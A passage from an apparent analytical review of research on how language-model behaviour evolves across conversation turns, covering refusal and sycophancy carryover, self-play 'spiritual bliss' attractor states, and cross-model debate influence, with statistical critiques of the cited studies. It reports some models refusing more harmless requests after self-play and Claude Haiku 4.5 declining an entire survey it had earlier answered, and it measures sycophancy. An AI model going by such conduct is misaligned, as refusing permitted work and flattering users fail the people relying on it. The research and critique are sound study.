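In general, if conversations have fixed refusal rates that average $\bar p$ and vary with variance $V$, pooling them gives

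$$\operatorname{Tr}(T) - 1 = \frac{V}{\bar p\,(1-\bar p)} .$$

If the average is 0.77, a standard deviation of 0.32 between conversations would be enough to produce the whole SORRY-Bench result. Differences that large are plausible because the requests range from writing an email that promotes a pyramid scheme to bypassing a motorcycle's speed limiter. The researchers also put similar requests next to each other, so a model that always refuses one kind of request would produce a run of refusals even without carryover.

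Economists know this problem from studies of employment. People who have worked in the past are more likely to work in the future. Working may change their later choices, or some people may be more inclined to work throughout. Heckman (1981), in *Heterogeneity and State Dependence*, called the first explanation true state dependence and the second spurious state dependence. In his analysis of married women's employment, estimates that adjusted poorly for lasting differences between people greatly overstated the effect of past work. For women past their childbearing years, an effect remained after better adjustment.

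One way to tell the two apart is to look more than one turn ahead. An early refusal remains informative in a mixture of conversations with fixed rates, because it helps to identify the kind of conversation, but its influence fades in a Markov chain. The table compares the mixture above with a chain that has the same trace.

| Turns after a refusal | Chance of refusal, mixture without memory | Chance of refusal, Markov chain |
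|---|---|---|
| 1 | 82% | 82% |
| 2 | 82% | 70% |
| 3 | 82% | 63% |
| 5 | 82% | 55% |
| 10 | 82% | 51% |

Simhi and colleagues ran a related test, to see whether turns before the latest one matter. They took the probability of a behaviour after $k$ turns that all showed it, then subtracted the probability when the earliest of those turns did not:

$$\Delta_k = P(+ \mid \underbrace{+,\dots,+}_{k}) - P(+ \mid \underbrace{+,\dots,+}_{k-1},\,-) .$$

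In a first-order chain, where the next state depends only on the latest one, $\Delta_2$ and $\Delta_3$ are zero. In the experiment, $\Delta_k$ fell sharply after $k=1$ but was still positive at two and three turns. The researchers conclude that models use information from several earlier turns, although the latest matters most. But the mixture without memory also gives positive, falling values, with $\Delta_1 = 0.64$, $\Delta_2 = 0.39$ and $\Delta_3 = 0.08$. The result therefore shows that a first-order chain is incomplete, but not whether earlier replies had any effect.

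Heckman's remedy is to give each individual a separate baseline, so that the analysis compares people with themselves. For conversations, the analysis would test whether a refusal is more likely after another refusal than is usual for that conversation. In conversations of only 20 turns, estimating separate baselines would make carryover look somewhat too small, but one can correct for that.

A separate baseline still would not be enough if the subject changes during the conversation. Heckman illustrates this with an urn of red and black balls, where someone replaces some of the balls at random after every draw. Each draw then helps to predict the next, and less so later ones, although no draw affects the contents. Similarly, in a conversation that wanders between subjects, an early refusal would help to predict later ones even if it had no effect on them. Looking further ahead would not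 reveal the difference, because the refusal's influence would appear to fade as in a real Markov chain. To rule this out, an experimenter has to control the questions.

### The same question after different replies

Simhi and colleagues did this for Llama-3.1-8B. They drew the conversations from a pool of only 200 questions, so that many questions appeared in several conversations. They then selected the questions that had appeared both after a reply with the behaviour and after a reply without it, and compared the model's answers in the two cases.

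The row labels in their published table appear to be swapped. The table gives a 17% chance that a refusal follows a refusal on Do-Not-Answer, compared with 89% in the main results. Swapping the labels back makes the table agree with the main results on this and the other five question sets. The trace is unaffected because it is the sum of the two rows.

| Questions | Similar questions in a row | Shuffled questions | Same question, Llama only |
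|---|---|---|---|
| Factual, Natural Questions | 1.13 | 1.00 | 1.03 |
| Factual, TriviaQA | 1.12 | 1.01 | 1.03 |
| Refusal, SORRY-Bench | 1.57 | 1.09 | 1.17 |
| Refusal, Do-Not-Answer | 1.59 | 1.04 | 1.05 |
| Sycophancy, user is right but unsure | 1.33 | 1.12 | 1.20 |
| Sycophancy, user is wrong but confident | 1.14 | 1.06 | 1.13 |

Most of the apparent carryover in refusals disappears when the question is held fixed. Llama refused the same SORRY-Bench questions 73% of the time after a refusal and 56% of the time after a compliant reply. On Do-Not-Answer, the rates were 88% and 83%. The published percentages are consistent with samples of 153 SORRY-Bench cases and 112 Do-Not-Answer cases after each kind of reply. If those were the sample sizes, the difference between the two rates is uncertain by about ±11 points on SORRY-Bench and ±9 on Do-Not-Answer, so the effect on Do-Not-Answer could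 be zero.

With an eigenvalue of 0.17, only 3% of the initial difference would remain after two turns. The main results are averages over three models, so the comparison with them is imperfect, but the fixed-question test supports a much smaller claim about carryover than the original traces do. Refusals had the most carryover in the main results, whereas sycophancy has slightly more in this test.

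The shuffled conversations, again with all three models, had an average trace of only 1.06. The researchers take this to mean that carryover depends on a coherent subject. That is possible, but similar questions asked in a row could produce a high trace even without carryover, and shuffling separates them. Shuffling hardly changed how often the models refused. The settled refusal rate on SORRY-Bench is 77% for the chain fitted to similar questions and 73% for the one fitted to shuffled questions. The order of the questions affected how refusals clustered, but the number of refusals seems to have depended on which questions were asked.

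The direction of carryover may differ between models. In *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models* (2026), an unrelated earlier refusal made seven of nine models less likely to comply with a later request and the other two more likely.

The "trap" in the subtitle refers to the models' activations. Simhi and colleagues averaged the activations at the first token separately for replies that showed a behaviour and replies that did not, then measured the angle between the two averages. The angle was 34 to 67 degrees for refusals and 6 to 14 degrees for factual errors. Across the 18 combinations of model and question set, the angle had a rank correlation of 0.78 with the trace. They suggest that a large angle makes it harder for a model to leave its current state.

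The shuffled conversations count against this explanation. For Llama on SORRY-Bench, the angle was 67 degrees with similar questions and 69 with shuffled ones, while the average trace for that set fell from 1.57 to 1.09. If the angle kept the model in the same behaviour, the trace should have stayed high in both orders. The angle probably measures how distinct a behaviour is inside the model, and refusals are very distinct, partly because they tend to begin with the same few words. The researchers say that the correlation does not establish a cause.

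### Two copies that start by disagreeing

In the later *Seeing the Forest for the Trees*, Simhi, Nikankin and colleagues (2026) did test a chain on unseen conversations. They gave two copies of a model opposing views on a two-option question and let them talk for ten rounds. One question was what hourly rate the model should charge for solving world hunger, with the options "Nothing, I just want to help" and "At least $200 an hour". Each copy ended every reply with its current choice, which the program removed before passing the reply to the other copy.

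The state at each round is whether the two choices agree. An agreeing pair disagrees at the next round with probability $a$, and a disagreeing pair agrees at the next round with probability $b$. The analysis includes only pairs that disagreed at the start, so under the two-state formula the share of agreeing pairs, $p_t$, starts at zero and approaches $b/(a+b)$.

Simhi and colleagues estimated $a$ and $b$ from 70% of the data and compared the resulting curve with the remaining 30%. Across three models and five sets of questions, the average error was 7.06 percentage points. Assuming a constant agreement rate gave an error of 12.22 points, and a second-order chain, which uses the last two states, gave an error of 6.26 points.

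The chain predicted about as well as the data allow. For Ministral and Qwen, two of the three models, there were at most about 40 held-out conversations per set of questions, so even a perfect forecast of the underlying rates would have missed the observed rates by five or six percentage points on average. But a constant forecast is a weak baseline, because every pair starts in disagreement and agreement can only rise from zero. Averaging the training conversations round by round would also have given a rising curve, with an expected error of roughly six or seven points. The chain usefully summarises that curve in two numbers, but there is no evidence that it predicts better than the round-by-round average.

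The two-state label also stays the same when both copies change their choice in the same round, which happened at least once in 48% of Ministral's conversations. Nor does it show when a copy's choice contradicts its argument. In the conversation about world hunger, one copy argued that being paid was the way to achieve "systemic change" and then chose to work for nothing.

The researchers also trained a linear classifier on the models' activations to separate agreeing turns from disagreeing ones, which gives every turn an internal agreement score. In individual conversations, this score was erratic, reversing direction at 54 to 71% of turns on average, depending on the model and the questions. A sequence of independent random numbers would reverse direction at two-thirds of turns, and a random walk at half.

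Averaged over many conversations, the score usually rose along with the agreement rate. Simhi and colleagues related the average score $\bar z_t$ to the chain's prediction by a power law,

$$\bar z_t \approx \alpha\, p_t^{\gamma} + \beta ,$$

and it fitted held-out conversations better than a flat line in 11 of 15 cases. They argue that averaging does more than reduce noise and reveals a structure that individual conversations lack. Their main evidence is that the fit was worse when they trained the classifier on randomly shuffled labels. This shows that the score contains information about agreement, but not that averaging does anything special. An average of 100 noisy scores has a tenth of the noise, which can make a weak trend visible. A curve with three adjustable parameters can also link almost any two series that both rise steadily.

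After one copy changed its choice to match the other's, its activations still differed from those of copies that had agreed from the start, though the difference shrank over the next three turns. Two pairs with the same label can therefore differ internally, depending on how recently they came to agree. If copies that switched recently are more likely to switch back, a first-order chain will not capture that effect. The second-order chain's slightly lower error would be consistent with such an effect.

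Differences between conversations could cause a larger problem. In Gemma, the third model, 61% of the pairs that began in disagreement also ended in disagreement. When the researchers grouped conversations by how their internal scores changed, they usually found one group, which moved towards agreement. But in several of Gemma's question sets they found two groups, and the larger one hardly moved.

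Such a split can affect a forecast. Suppose that 60% of pairs never agree, and that each of the others has a 20% chance of agreeing in each round and, once it agrees, never disagrees again. A single chain fitted to nine rounds of these data has $a = 0$, because no pair leaves agreement, and $b = 0.049$, from averaging over all disagreeing pairs.

| Round | Actual share agreeing | Fitted chain |
|---|---|---|
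| 1 | 8% | 5% |
| 3 | 20% | 14% |
| 5 | 27% | 22% |
| 9 | 35% | 36% |
| 30 | 40% | 78% |
| Long run | 40% | 100% |

Over the nine rounds, the chain's average error is under four points, compared with the published 7.06, so it would pass a test on new conversations of the same length. But it predicts that every pair will eventually agree, when 60% never will. Running some conversations for 30 rounds would reveal this mistake, as would fitting the chain to the first three rounds and forecasting the other six.

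In larger groups too, a mathematical model can correctly predict how fast opinions converge but not where they end up. In *Opinion Consensus Formation Among Networked Large Language Models*, Yazici, Kayaalp and colleagues (2026) tested the DeGroot model, in which each participant repeatedly adopts a weighted average of its neighbours' opinions. Disagreement among the language models shrank exponentially, at a rate closely related to the second-largest eigenvalue of the matrix of weights. The DeGroot model also predicts that the group will settle on a weighted average of its initial opinions, but the final opinion depended little on the initial ones and strongly on the subject and the language models' biases.

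## End states of models that talk to copies of themselves

The groups of models that formed a shared opinion had a question to discuss, but experimenters have also connected two copies of one model with no question or task. No user steers such a conversation, so its course depends only on the model, the opening instruction and the program that passes messages between the copies. If conversations between language models have attractors, they should be easiest to find in this setup.

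### Spiritual bliss in Claude Opus 4

In May 2025, Anthropic described conversations between two instances of Claude Opus 4 in the model's system card, a developer's report on its tests of a new model. The instructions were short and open-ended, such as "You have complete freedom" or "Feel free to pursue whatever you want". In 90 to 100% of the conversations, the instances quickly turned to consciousness and the nature of their own existence. Later they thanked each other profusely, and their messages became spiritual or poetic. By turn 30, most conversations had reached themes such as cosmic unity, often with Sanskrit words, strings of emoji or blank messages. Anthropic called this the "spiritual bliss" attractor state.

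The card's figure of 90 to 100% is the share of conversations that turn to consciousness, but readers sometimes apply it to bliss, the last phase. The forum post *‘Spiritual bliss’ attractor state*, for example, puts the share that reach bliss at about 100%. Anthropic says only that "most" do. It also counted words and emoji in 200 conversations of 30 turns, but an estimate from those counts depends on which sign is taken to indicate bliss. "Eternal" appears in 99.5% of the transcripts, the folded-hands emoji in 42.5% and the om symbol in 32%.

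A single unusual transcript can also account for most of an average like this. The spiral emoji appears 15 times per transcript on average, or about 3,000 times in total, but 2,725 of those are in one transcript.

The program also forced the conversations to continue. When Anthropic let the instances stop, they did so after about seven turns. They had discussed consciousness and thanked each other by then, but usually hadn't reached the spiritual phase. If conversations averaged seven turns and the chance of stopping were the same at every turn, only 1% would reach turn 30. The spiritual phase may therefore be rare in conversations that the instances can end.

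When Anthropic showed Claude Opus 4 the transcripts, the model described the state in them as positive and joyous, assuming it has experiences at all. But instances that could end the conversation usually did so before reaching bliss, so calling the state pleasant doesn't mean the model steers towards it.

The best evidence that bliss has a wide basin comes from conversations with a task. In automated audits, the model had a role or job, sometimes a harmful one, and about 13% of these runs still entered the state within 50 turns. One began with a plan for darknet nodes and cryptocurrency tumbling and ended with "The gateless gate stands open." It is unclear how much the auditor contributed. A Claude model played the user in another experiment in the same card. If a Claude model also ran these audits, they were close to self-play.

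The only count, 13% of audits in bliss by turn 50, is compatible with two different forecasts. If every audit had the same risk of entering bliss at each turn, that risk was about 0.28%. At that rate, 24% of audits would have entered bliss by turn 100 and 43% by turn 200. If some audits were prone to bliss and the rest were immune, the share might have stayed at 13% however long they ran. Anthropic also did not push any conversation out of bliss to see whether it came back, so the evidence for calling bliss an "attractor" is that conversations that began differently ended similarly.

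### Later Claude models

For the system card of Claude Mythos Preview (2026), Anthropic ran 200 conversations of 30 turns with each of several models, using different phrasings of "You may act freely in this open-ended context". The most common subject and the way conversations wound down differed from model to model. One value in the table, for how Haiku 4.5's conversations ended, comes from *Open-Ended Self-Interactions*, a summary whose figures are approximate readings of the card's charts.

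| Model | Most common subject | Common end state |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.1 | Consciousness | Spiritual bliss (32%) |
| Haiku 4.5 | The conversation itself (50%) | Exchanges of single emoji (about 65%) |
| Opus 4.6 | Whether the exchange is a performance (46%) | Exchanges of single emoji (57%) |
| Mythos Preview | Uncertainty about its own experience (50%) | Circular talk about being unable to finish (55%) |

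Consciousness was the main subject in 72% of Sonnet 4's conversations but in fewer than 5% of those by Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview. Bliss disappeared from the 4.5 generation onwards. Opus 4's end state would not have predicted those of its successors, so end states are specific to a particular trained model rather than a general result of self-play.

The numbers also depend on how the analyst sorts the conversations. *Open-Ended Self-Interactions* estimates from the chart that about 35% of Opus 4's conversations were mainly about consciousness, far below the 90 to 100% in the first card. Both figures can be right, because a conversation can explore consciousness early on and spend most of its length on something else.

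Several of these end states look like ways of replying when a conversation is over but the program prompts for another message. Single emoji and blank messages, for example, are about the shortest possible replies to a goodbye. In one conversation between copies of Mythos Preview, they wrote a sonnet together and then tried to say goodbye. One promised to let any further symbol be the last word, the other thanked it for "taking on the holding", and the farewells continued until the turn limit.

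Another test in the same card suggests that a model can reach this kind of ending without a second copy. Anthropic sent Mythos Preview the word "hi" repeatedly. For roughly seven turns, the model expressed confusion and remarked on the pattern. It then began writing entertainment, often a long serial story about a cast of animals, which it escalated over 50 to 100 turns. Eventually its replies shrank to one or two emoji or to "hi". The user's message never changed, so the changes must have come from the model and its growing transcript. If the experiment had stopped at 30 turns, in the middle of the stories, an analyst might have called storytelling the end state.

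Anthropic's system cards for Claude Opus 5 (July 2026) and for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 (September 2026) have no section on open-ended self-interactions. In the September card, Anthropic assesses the model's welfare mainly through interviews, choices between tasks, and signs of emotion in training and use.

### Sixty messages and six phases

Models from other developers also reach something like bliss. In *Worldviews in Large Language Models*, Lopez-Sola, Chandaria and Laukkonen (2026) ran five dialogues between two copies of each of seven models from six developers. Each dialogue opened with "Hello!" and had 30 messages from each copy. The same instruction gave both copies "complete freedom to explore any topic, idea, or direction that calls to you".

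A judge model sorted overlapping stretches of 14 messages into six phases. In order, the phases are ordinary exchange of information, reflection on the conversation itself, philosophy, gratitude, spiritual or meditative language, and "symbolic compression", in which messages shrink to symbols and short repeated phrases. The researchers counted the last two phases as bliss.

Qwen3 235B, DeepSeek V4 Flash, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite and Claude Sonnet 4.5 reached these phases in the first half of the dialogue and stayed there. Grok 4.3, GPT-4.1 nano and Claude Haiku 4.5 mostly remained in earlier phases. Of the 30 dialogues by the six models that also took the surveys, 21 ended in bliss. The first four models can account for only 20 of those, so at least one came from Grok or GPT-4.1 nano.

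Staying in bliss for the whole second half of a dialogue is better evidence of persistence than a single observation at turn 30. Lopez-Sola and colleagues also plotted how fast the phase was changing against the phase itself. The rate approached zero in the bliss phases, which they call consistent with a stable node (a point that a system approaches smoothly from all sides). But the scale stops at 6, and a score at the top can't rise any further, so the rate of increase would fall to zero there whatever was happening in the text.

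The scale can also detect only the bliss attractor. In one dialogue, Grok kept writing messages that began "Let's stay inside the flood docket and watch", each about the next hearing or appeal in an invented lawsuit. Most readers would call this conversation stuck. The judge placed it in phase 1, "initialization", because it contained no philosophy or gratitude. Lopez-Sola and colleagues report that models outside the bliss group keep cycling through the earlier phases without settling, but a model that settled on something else would also get low or unsettled phase scores. The judge's instructions also described the bliss attractor as a documented pattern that AI conversations tend to converge towards, and offered no option outside the six phases.

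Lopez-Sola and colleagues conclude that different starting points lead to the same end state, and therefore that the attractor reflects the dynamics of dialogue and not a particular model or prompt. Their extra runs with DeepSeek are evidence against this. All five of DeepSeek's standard dialogues reached bliss. Three more had the same instruction but opened with an arithmetic problem instead of "Hello!", and none of them reached it. If the opening made no difference, the chance that the three failures among these eight runs would be exactly the three arithmetic runs is 1 in 56. Two dialogues in which the copies played tax accountants, one honest and one who helps clients evade taxes, did not reach bliss either. For DeepSeek, then, the basin of attraction seems to exclude some ordinary starting points, at least within 60 messages.

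The result for Sonnet 4.5 conflicts with Anthropic's finding that bliss vanished from the 4.5 generation onwards, probably in large part because the two studies defined bliss differently. Anthropic looked for capitalised affirmations, infinity symbols and celebratory emoji. The published Sonnet 4.5 dialogue ends with lines such as "In peaceful silence and deep recognition", which are meditative but contain none of these. A conversation winding down into farewells can also resemble symbolic compression. Lopez-Sola and colleagues tried to exclude such cases by requiring at least four consecutive stretches in phase 4 or above before the final repetition, but gratitude is phase 4, so a long, grateful goodbye could still qualify. The instructions also differed, and an invitation to follow whatever "calls to you" may make spiritual language more likely.

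### Safety after a dialogue

Lopez-Sola and colleagues then tested whether a finished dialogue changes how a model behaves. They left the dialogue in the model's context and sent the model one of 300 harmful requests from fields such as chemistry and medicine. The share of safe answers rose in all five models that had room to improve. The rise was large for Gemini, Qwen and DeepSeek, modest for Grok and very small for GPT-4.1 nano.

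Safety improved more after dialogues that ended in bliss than after other dialogues. However, the blissful dialogues came mainly from Gemini, Qwen and DeepSeek, while the others came mainly from Grok and GPT-4.1 nano, so the comparison is largely between models. Lopez-Sola and colleagues are cautious about crediting bliss for the difference. They also found that a dialogue about arithmetic, with no spiritual content, made DeepSeek safer.

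The grading may have exaggerated the benefit because it counted any answer with no informative content as safe, so a vague or poetic reply to a dangerous question would pass. To check for excessive caution, the researchers also sent 250 harmless questions that merely sound dangerous, such as how to kill a Python process. Gemini and DeepSeek refused no more of these than before, while Grok refused about six times as many. Gemini and DeepSeek had therefore not begun to refuse everything, but their answers to the harmful requests may have been less specific rather than deliberate refusals.

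The effect of a dialogue on a model's later answers is clearer in Haiku 4.5. The model answered all 42 questions of a survey about its view of the world in a fresh context, but declined all 42 when its own dialogue was still in the context. It wrote that the conversation had established that it lacked privileged access to the truth about its own nature, and that it would not go back to "performing certainty".

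### System builders, word salad and clusters

Informal self-play experiments from early 2026 covered many more models, using five open-ended starting messages and 30-turn conversations. The end states varied and were often odd. GPT-5.2 tended to design protocols and decision systems, Grok 4.1 Fast produced strings of invented words run together, and Claude models ended in stillness or by explaining why they were no longer replying.

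One of these experiments comes close to the disturbance test that the formal studies lack. Its system prompt told GPT-5.2 not to build its usual systems. The conversation began normally, but a branching decision procedure had appeared by turn 22. In three runs with the same prohibition and an instruction to talk about climbing, GPT-5.2 stayed on climbing but analysed it as a series of technical failures and their causes. The subject was easier to change than the manner, which fits Ko and Geiping's finding that models converge in manner after one subtracts the topic. However, a standing prohibition differs from a single push because it stays in the context throughout and names what it forbids.

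The starting messages are an obvious weakness of such experiments. All five stressed freedom or openness, in phrases such as "Go wherever feels right", and Anthropic's instructions were similar. The conversations might end differently if they began with a dry notice that two programs were about to exchange messages for a test. Single transcripts can also mislead. In one, Claude Opus 4.5 wrote that it had been a human facilitator all along. The message began with a label that normally marks the user's turn, so the model may simply have continued the text as a new speaker. The partner replied with a question, and the announcement looked like an end state only because of the turn limit.

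Some researchers use "attractor" without following a conversation as it unfolds. *Mapping LLM attractor states* describes an experiment in which DeepSeek V3 received 1,000 long conversations from a public collection. After each one, the model had to say which part of it was "most alive right now". Its answers formed five clusters according to each of four statistical methods.

A simple classifier given only the conversation predicted the cluster of the answer on held-out data with a kappa of 0.505, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The answer thus depended heavily on the preceding conversation, which is evidence against a single attractor. For instance, one cluster consisted of sensual answers, and about a fifth of the conversations were close to pornographic. The clusters might be separate basins, but showing that would require continuing the conversations. They might also come from the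 unusual question. A reader of the post suggested asking the model to describe its processing state instead and checking whether the same clusters appeared. Some 2025 work on self-referential prompting, which instructs a model to attend to its own processing, uses "attractor" in the same loose way, for the similar self-descriptions that different models give.

### Amplification of a small bias

The essayist Scott Alexander explains spiritual bliss as the amplification of a small bias. Claude leans towards warm, open-minded talk about consciousness, but too slightly for most users to notice. In self-play, each copy receives a message that already leans this way and adds a little more.

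A simple equation shows when this works. Let $w_t$ measure how spiritual message $t$ is, with 0 for ordinary conversation. Suppose that each reply keeps a fraction $r$ of the level of the message it answers and adds a bias $\beta$:

$$w_{t+1} = r\,w_t + \beta .$$

When a copy answers a copy, the level settles at

$$w^* = \frac{\beta}{1-r}.$$

With $\beta = 1$ and $r = 0.9$, the settled level is 10, and half of the rise takes 6.6 messages. If the model talks to a user whose messages stay at level 0, its replies stay at level 1. The same model therefore seems almost neutral in ordinary use and ten times as spiritual in self-play. If $r$ is 1 or more, there is no settled level, and the messages become more extreme until they can't go any further, which might describe a transcript with thousands of spirals.

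This version of the explanation is testable. Before running any dialogue, an experimenter could send single messages of different intensity to one copy, measure $r$ and $\beta$ from its replies, and calculate how fast self-play should escalate and where it should stop. None of these self-play experiments did this. The prediction would need precise measurements, because raising $r$ from 0.9 to 0.95 doubles the settled level. It also assumes that a reply depends only on the latest message, although the copies receive the whole transcript.

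By the martingale argument, a model that updated correctly on the text and sampled without distortion would not move towards any character on average. The amplification explanation therefore requires the model's replies to be systematically a little more spiritual than the conversation warrants.

A bias in the opening message is also not enough to explain the difference. In a typical first message, Opus 4 asks what kind of consciousness or experience its partner has, and Mythos Preview asks "What's your experience like right now?" Despite these similar openings, Opus 4 often ends in bliss and Mythos Preview in coherent talk about being unable to stop. In the equation, the models would need to differ in $r$ or $\beta$, which describe how a model responds once its partner becomes effusive. With $\beta = 1$ and $r = 0.5$, the level would settle at 2 instead of 10.

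### Pretraining or character training?

Amplification explains how a small bias grows, but not where it comes from. One suggestion is pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict ordinary text. Later stages include nothing like a long conversation between two chatbots, so in one the assistant behavior might weaken and patterns from pretraining might return. If so, end states should be highly repetitive and otherwise resemble the output of a model that has only been pretrained, and models built on the same pretrained base should reach similar end states.

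Runs on OLMo, a family of open models with published training checkpoints, partly support this idea and partly contradict it. Early in fine-tuning on example answers, the conversations got stuck on lists of safety rules. At a later checkpoint, every run fell into an exact two-message cycle, much like repeated paraphrasing. After training on preferences between answers, the conversations became varied and included programming tutorials and stories whose plots advanced. Early in reinforcement learning, the copies discussed physics and gene editing, but by step 2,300 four out of five runs ended in meditative calm. The early repetition is consistent with a model close to its pretrained state. But fine-tuning and reinforcement learning changed how the conversations ended even though the pretraining was the same, and the calm appeared late, when the model had moved furthest from its base. The exact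 proportions are unreliable because there were only about five runs per checkpoint.

The surveys by Lopez-Sola and colleagues offer indirect support for a return to pretraining. The researchers asked models whether the world is good, safe, enticing and alive. A pretrained Llama model gave answers within the human range on three of these four scales, and its post-trained version scored lower on the same three. Self-play raised the scores of the six models they surveyed on all four scales and brought them closer to the human range, as one would expect if it partly undid post-training. But the scores could also have risen because the models had just been exchanging expressions of gratitude. The researchers did not compare a model's answers after self-play with those of its own pretrained base.

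Character training is the other obvious source. Developers train a model to be curious, warm and appreciative, and two such characters with no task may well end up expressing appreciation for each other. If so, the end state should change when a developer changes the character, even if the loop and the prompt stay the same. The changes across successive Claude models fit this well. Anthropic says that bliss "emerged without intentional training for such behaviors", but it could still be a side effect of training for something else.

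Anthropic's own character training can't be the whole cause, because Gemini, DeepSeek and Qwen models also reached the spiritual phases. But these models may have acquired a similar character. Lopez-Sola and colleagues point out that models from different developers share training text, are trained on one another's outputs and undergo broadly similar post-training. Some later models may also have been trained on descriptions of the bliss state.

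A fairly simple experiment would separate these explanations. Researchers would train a warm version and a terse version of one pretrained model, then run each in self-play from the same varied openings. The two versions should converge on the same end state if pretraining determines it, but not if character does. If amplification is at work, $r$ and $\beta$, measured from single replies before any self-play, should predict how far each version goes.

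## How two different models pull each other's conversation

In self-play, a model talks to itself. If the end states it reaches are properties of the model, they should help predict what happens in mixed-play, where its partner is a different model. Ko and Geiping tested this by running the same debates in both settings and comparing each model's final replies.

### Reference points from self-play

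The 20 topics ranged from the death penalty to Pokémon GO. One debater was instructed that it "intrinsically" believed the case for, say, tuition-free college, and the other that it believed the case against. After a neutral opening message, they debated for 20 turns. Seven models took part in mixed-play. The results list 17 pairs, but the pair of Grok 4.1 and Qwen 3.5 appears twice, so there were 16 different pairings. GPT-4.1 nano had only one partner, GPT-4o mini.

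A model's reference point for a topic is the embedding of its last self-play reply on that topic, minus the topic's average embedding. These points are useful only if they differ between models. Ko and Geiping measure this with basin separation, which is the average squared distance between a model's end points and those of its nearest neighbour, divided by the spread of the model's own end points. They treat any score above 1 as a sign that the regions are separate, and the scores ranged from 1.50 for Nemotron to 4.08 for Gemini Flash.

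However, no model could have scored below 1. Let $\mu_A$ be the centre of model A's end points and $W_A$ their average squared distance from it. The definition then works out as

$$S_{\text{basin}}(A) = 1 + \frac{W_B}{W_A} + \frac{\lVert \mu_A-\mu_B\rVert^2}{W_A},$$

where B is the nearest neighbour. Two models with identical regions would score 2. Gemini Flash would score 2.99 even if its region had the same centre as that of GPT-4o mini, simply because its own end points vary less.

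The centres do differ, though. Even between the closest neighbours, the squared distance is about five times what chance would produce with 20 topics. It is less clear that the regions attract. Between the first turn and the last, the spread across topics shrank for Gemini Flash, GPT-4o mini and Qwen but grew for the other five models tested in self-play. So a model can have a recognisable manner at the end of a debate even if its debates have not become more alike.

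### Four measures of influence

Imagine a map on which model A's reference point lies 10 km west of model B's. When the two models debate each other, A ends 3 km east and 8 km north of its own reference point. B ends 4 km west and 1 km north of its own. Ko and Geiping's four measures then have these values:

| Measure | Definition | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Pair contraction | Share by which the distance between the two models shrinks | From 10 to 7.6 km, or 24% |
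| Partnerward pull | Movement towards the partner's reference point along the line between the two | 0.3 for A, 0.4 for B |
| Dominance | Pull on the partner minus pull on the model | 0.1 for A over B |
| Off-axis drift | Movement at right angles to the line | 0.8 for A, 0.1 for B |

Pull and drift are fractions of the distance between the reference points. In symbols, if $s_A$ and $s_B$ are the reference points and $m_A$ is where A ends in mixed-play, the pull on A is

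$$\alpha_A = \frac{(m_A-s_A)\cdot(s_B-s_A)}{\lVert s_B-s_A\rVert^2}.$$

A model can show a positive pull without getting closer to its partner's usual end point. In the example, A moves 3 km in B's direction but ends 10.6 km from B's reference point, farther away than it started.

Contraction averaged 23.6% and ranged from −1.3% for Grok and Gemini Flash to 68.0% for the two GPT models. Claude Haiku had the lowest pull and came out as dominant in all five of its pairings, although its margin over Qwen was within the uncertainty. GPT-4.1 nano had the highest pull, but it was paired with only one other model, so this may not be a general trait.

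The pulls and drifts give a rough idea of how well self-play predicts mixed-play. Pythagoras' theorem converts them into the distance between a model's final reply and each of three possible forecasts: its own reference point, its partner's, and the point halfway between. In the table, 1 is the distance between the two reference points. The last three columns are approximate because they are calculated from each model's averages.

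| Model | Pull | Off-axis drift | Error, own point | Error, partner's point | Error, halfway |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 nano | 0.67 | 0.79 | 1.03 | 0.86 | 0.81 |
| Nemotron | 0.59 | 0.87 | 1.05 | 0.96 | 0.88 |
| Gemini Flash | 0.54 | 0.87 | 1.02 | 0.98 | 0.87 |
| Grok 4.1 | 0.52 | 0.89 | 1.03 | 1.01 | 0.89 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.44 | 0.77 | 0.89 | 0.95 | 0.78 |
| Qwen 3.5 | 0.36 | 0.77 | 0.85 | 1.01 | 0.79 |
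| Claude Haiku | 0.27 | 0.73 | 0.78 | 1.04 | 0.77 |

The halfway point is the best of the three guesses for every model, but it still misses by about 0.8 of the distance between the reference points. Using each model's measured pull instead would barely reduce the error, because the off-axis drift would remain and is almost as large. Self-play therefore predicts direction much better than position.

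Most of that error has little to do with the partner. As a baseline, Ko and Geiping replaced each mixed-play reply with the same model's self-play reply on another topic. The average drift was 0.752, against 0.817 in the real debates. A model's end points vary so much between topics that any single one is a poor forecast.

### Pull without influence

This variation also distorts the measured pull, a problem that Ko and Geiping do not discuss. Suppose Grok's self-play debate about zoos ends unusually far from Gemini's. Grok's next debate about zoos will probably end nearer to its average, and therefore nearer to Gemini, even if Gemini has no influence on it. The formula would count this as pull, but it is the same regression to the mean that makes a die appear to have a restoring force.

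In the formula, $s_A$ appears both in the movement $m_A - s_A$ and in the line $s_B - s_A$, so any noise in it pushes both in the same direction. If $N_A$ and $N_B$ are the variances of the noise and $D$ is the true distance between the models, the expected pull without any influence is roughly

$$\alpha_A \approx \frac{N_A}{D^2+N_A+N_B}.$$

For two equally noisy models with no true difference, it is one half.

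The appendices contain a baseline for off-axis drift but none for pull. We can still use the published figures to estimate a rough upper limit on the pull that noise alone would produce, by treating all of a model's variation between topics as noise. For pull towards a model's nearest neighbour, this limit is 1 divided by the model's basin separation, which gives 0.67 for Nemotron, 0.65 for Grok, 0.43 for Claude Haiku and 0.25 for Gemini Flash. Noise could therefore account for the whole average pull on five of the seven models, all except Gemini Flash and GPT-4.1 nano.

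Noise also affects which model looks dominant, because the model with more variable end points appears to give way. Gemini Flash's end points vary least, so noise alone would make it look dominant in every pairing. The next table shows its five pairings, where a positive number means the partner dominates.

| Partner of Gemini Flash | Dominance from noise alone, at most | Measured dominance | Contraction |
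|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku | −0.33 | 0.48 | 37% |
| Qwen 3.5 | −0.20 | 0.40 | 17% |
| GPT-4o mini | −0.24 | 0.25 | 53% |
| Nemotron | −0.54 | −0.16 | 40% |
| Grok 4.1 | −0.50 | −0.33 | −1% |

Claude Haiku, Qwen and GPT-4o mini dominate Gemini Flash even though noise biases the result against them, so their influence is probably real. Gemini's apparent dominance over Grok could arise without any influence, and the two models ended no closer together than in self-play. Running each self-play debate twice would remove most of this bias, because one run could supply the starting point and the other the line.

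Contraction is less affected by noise, because it compares two distances and noise lengthens both. It should be about zero if the models don't influence each other, so an average of 23.6% is good evidence that partners end up more alike. But they may be converging in subject matter rather than character. The two mixed-play replies come from the same conversation, whereas the reference points come from two different ones, and speakers who have been discussing the same example will also sound more alike. A fairer comparison would use the distance between two models' replies in conversations about the same topics.

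### What the partners pick up

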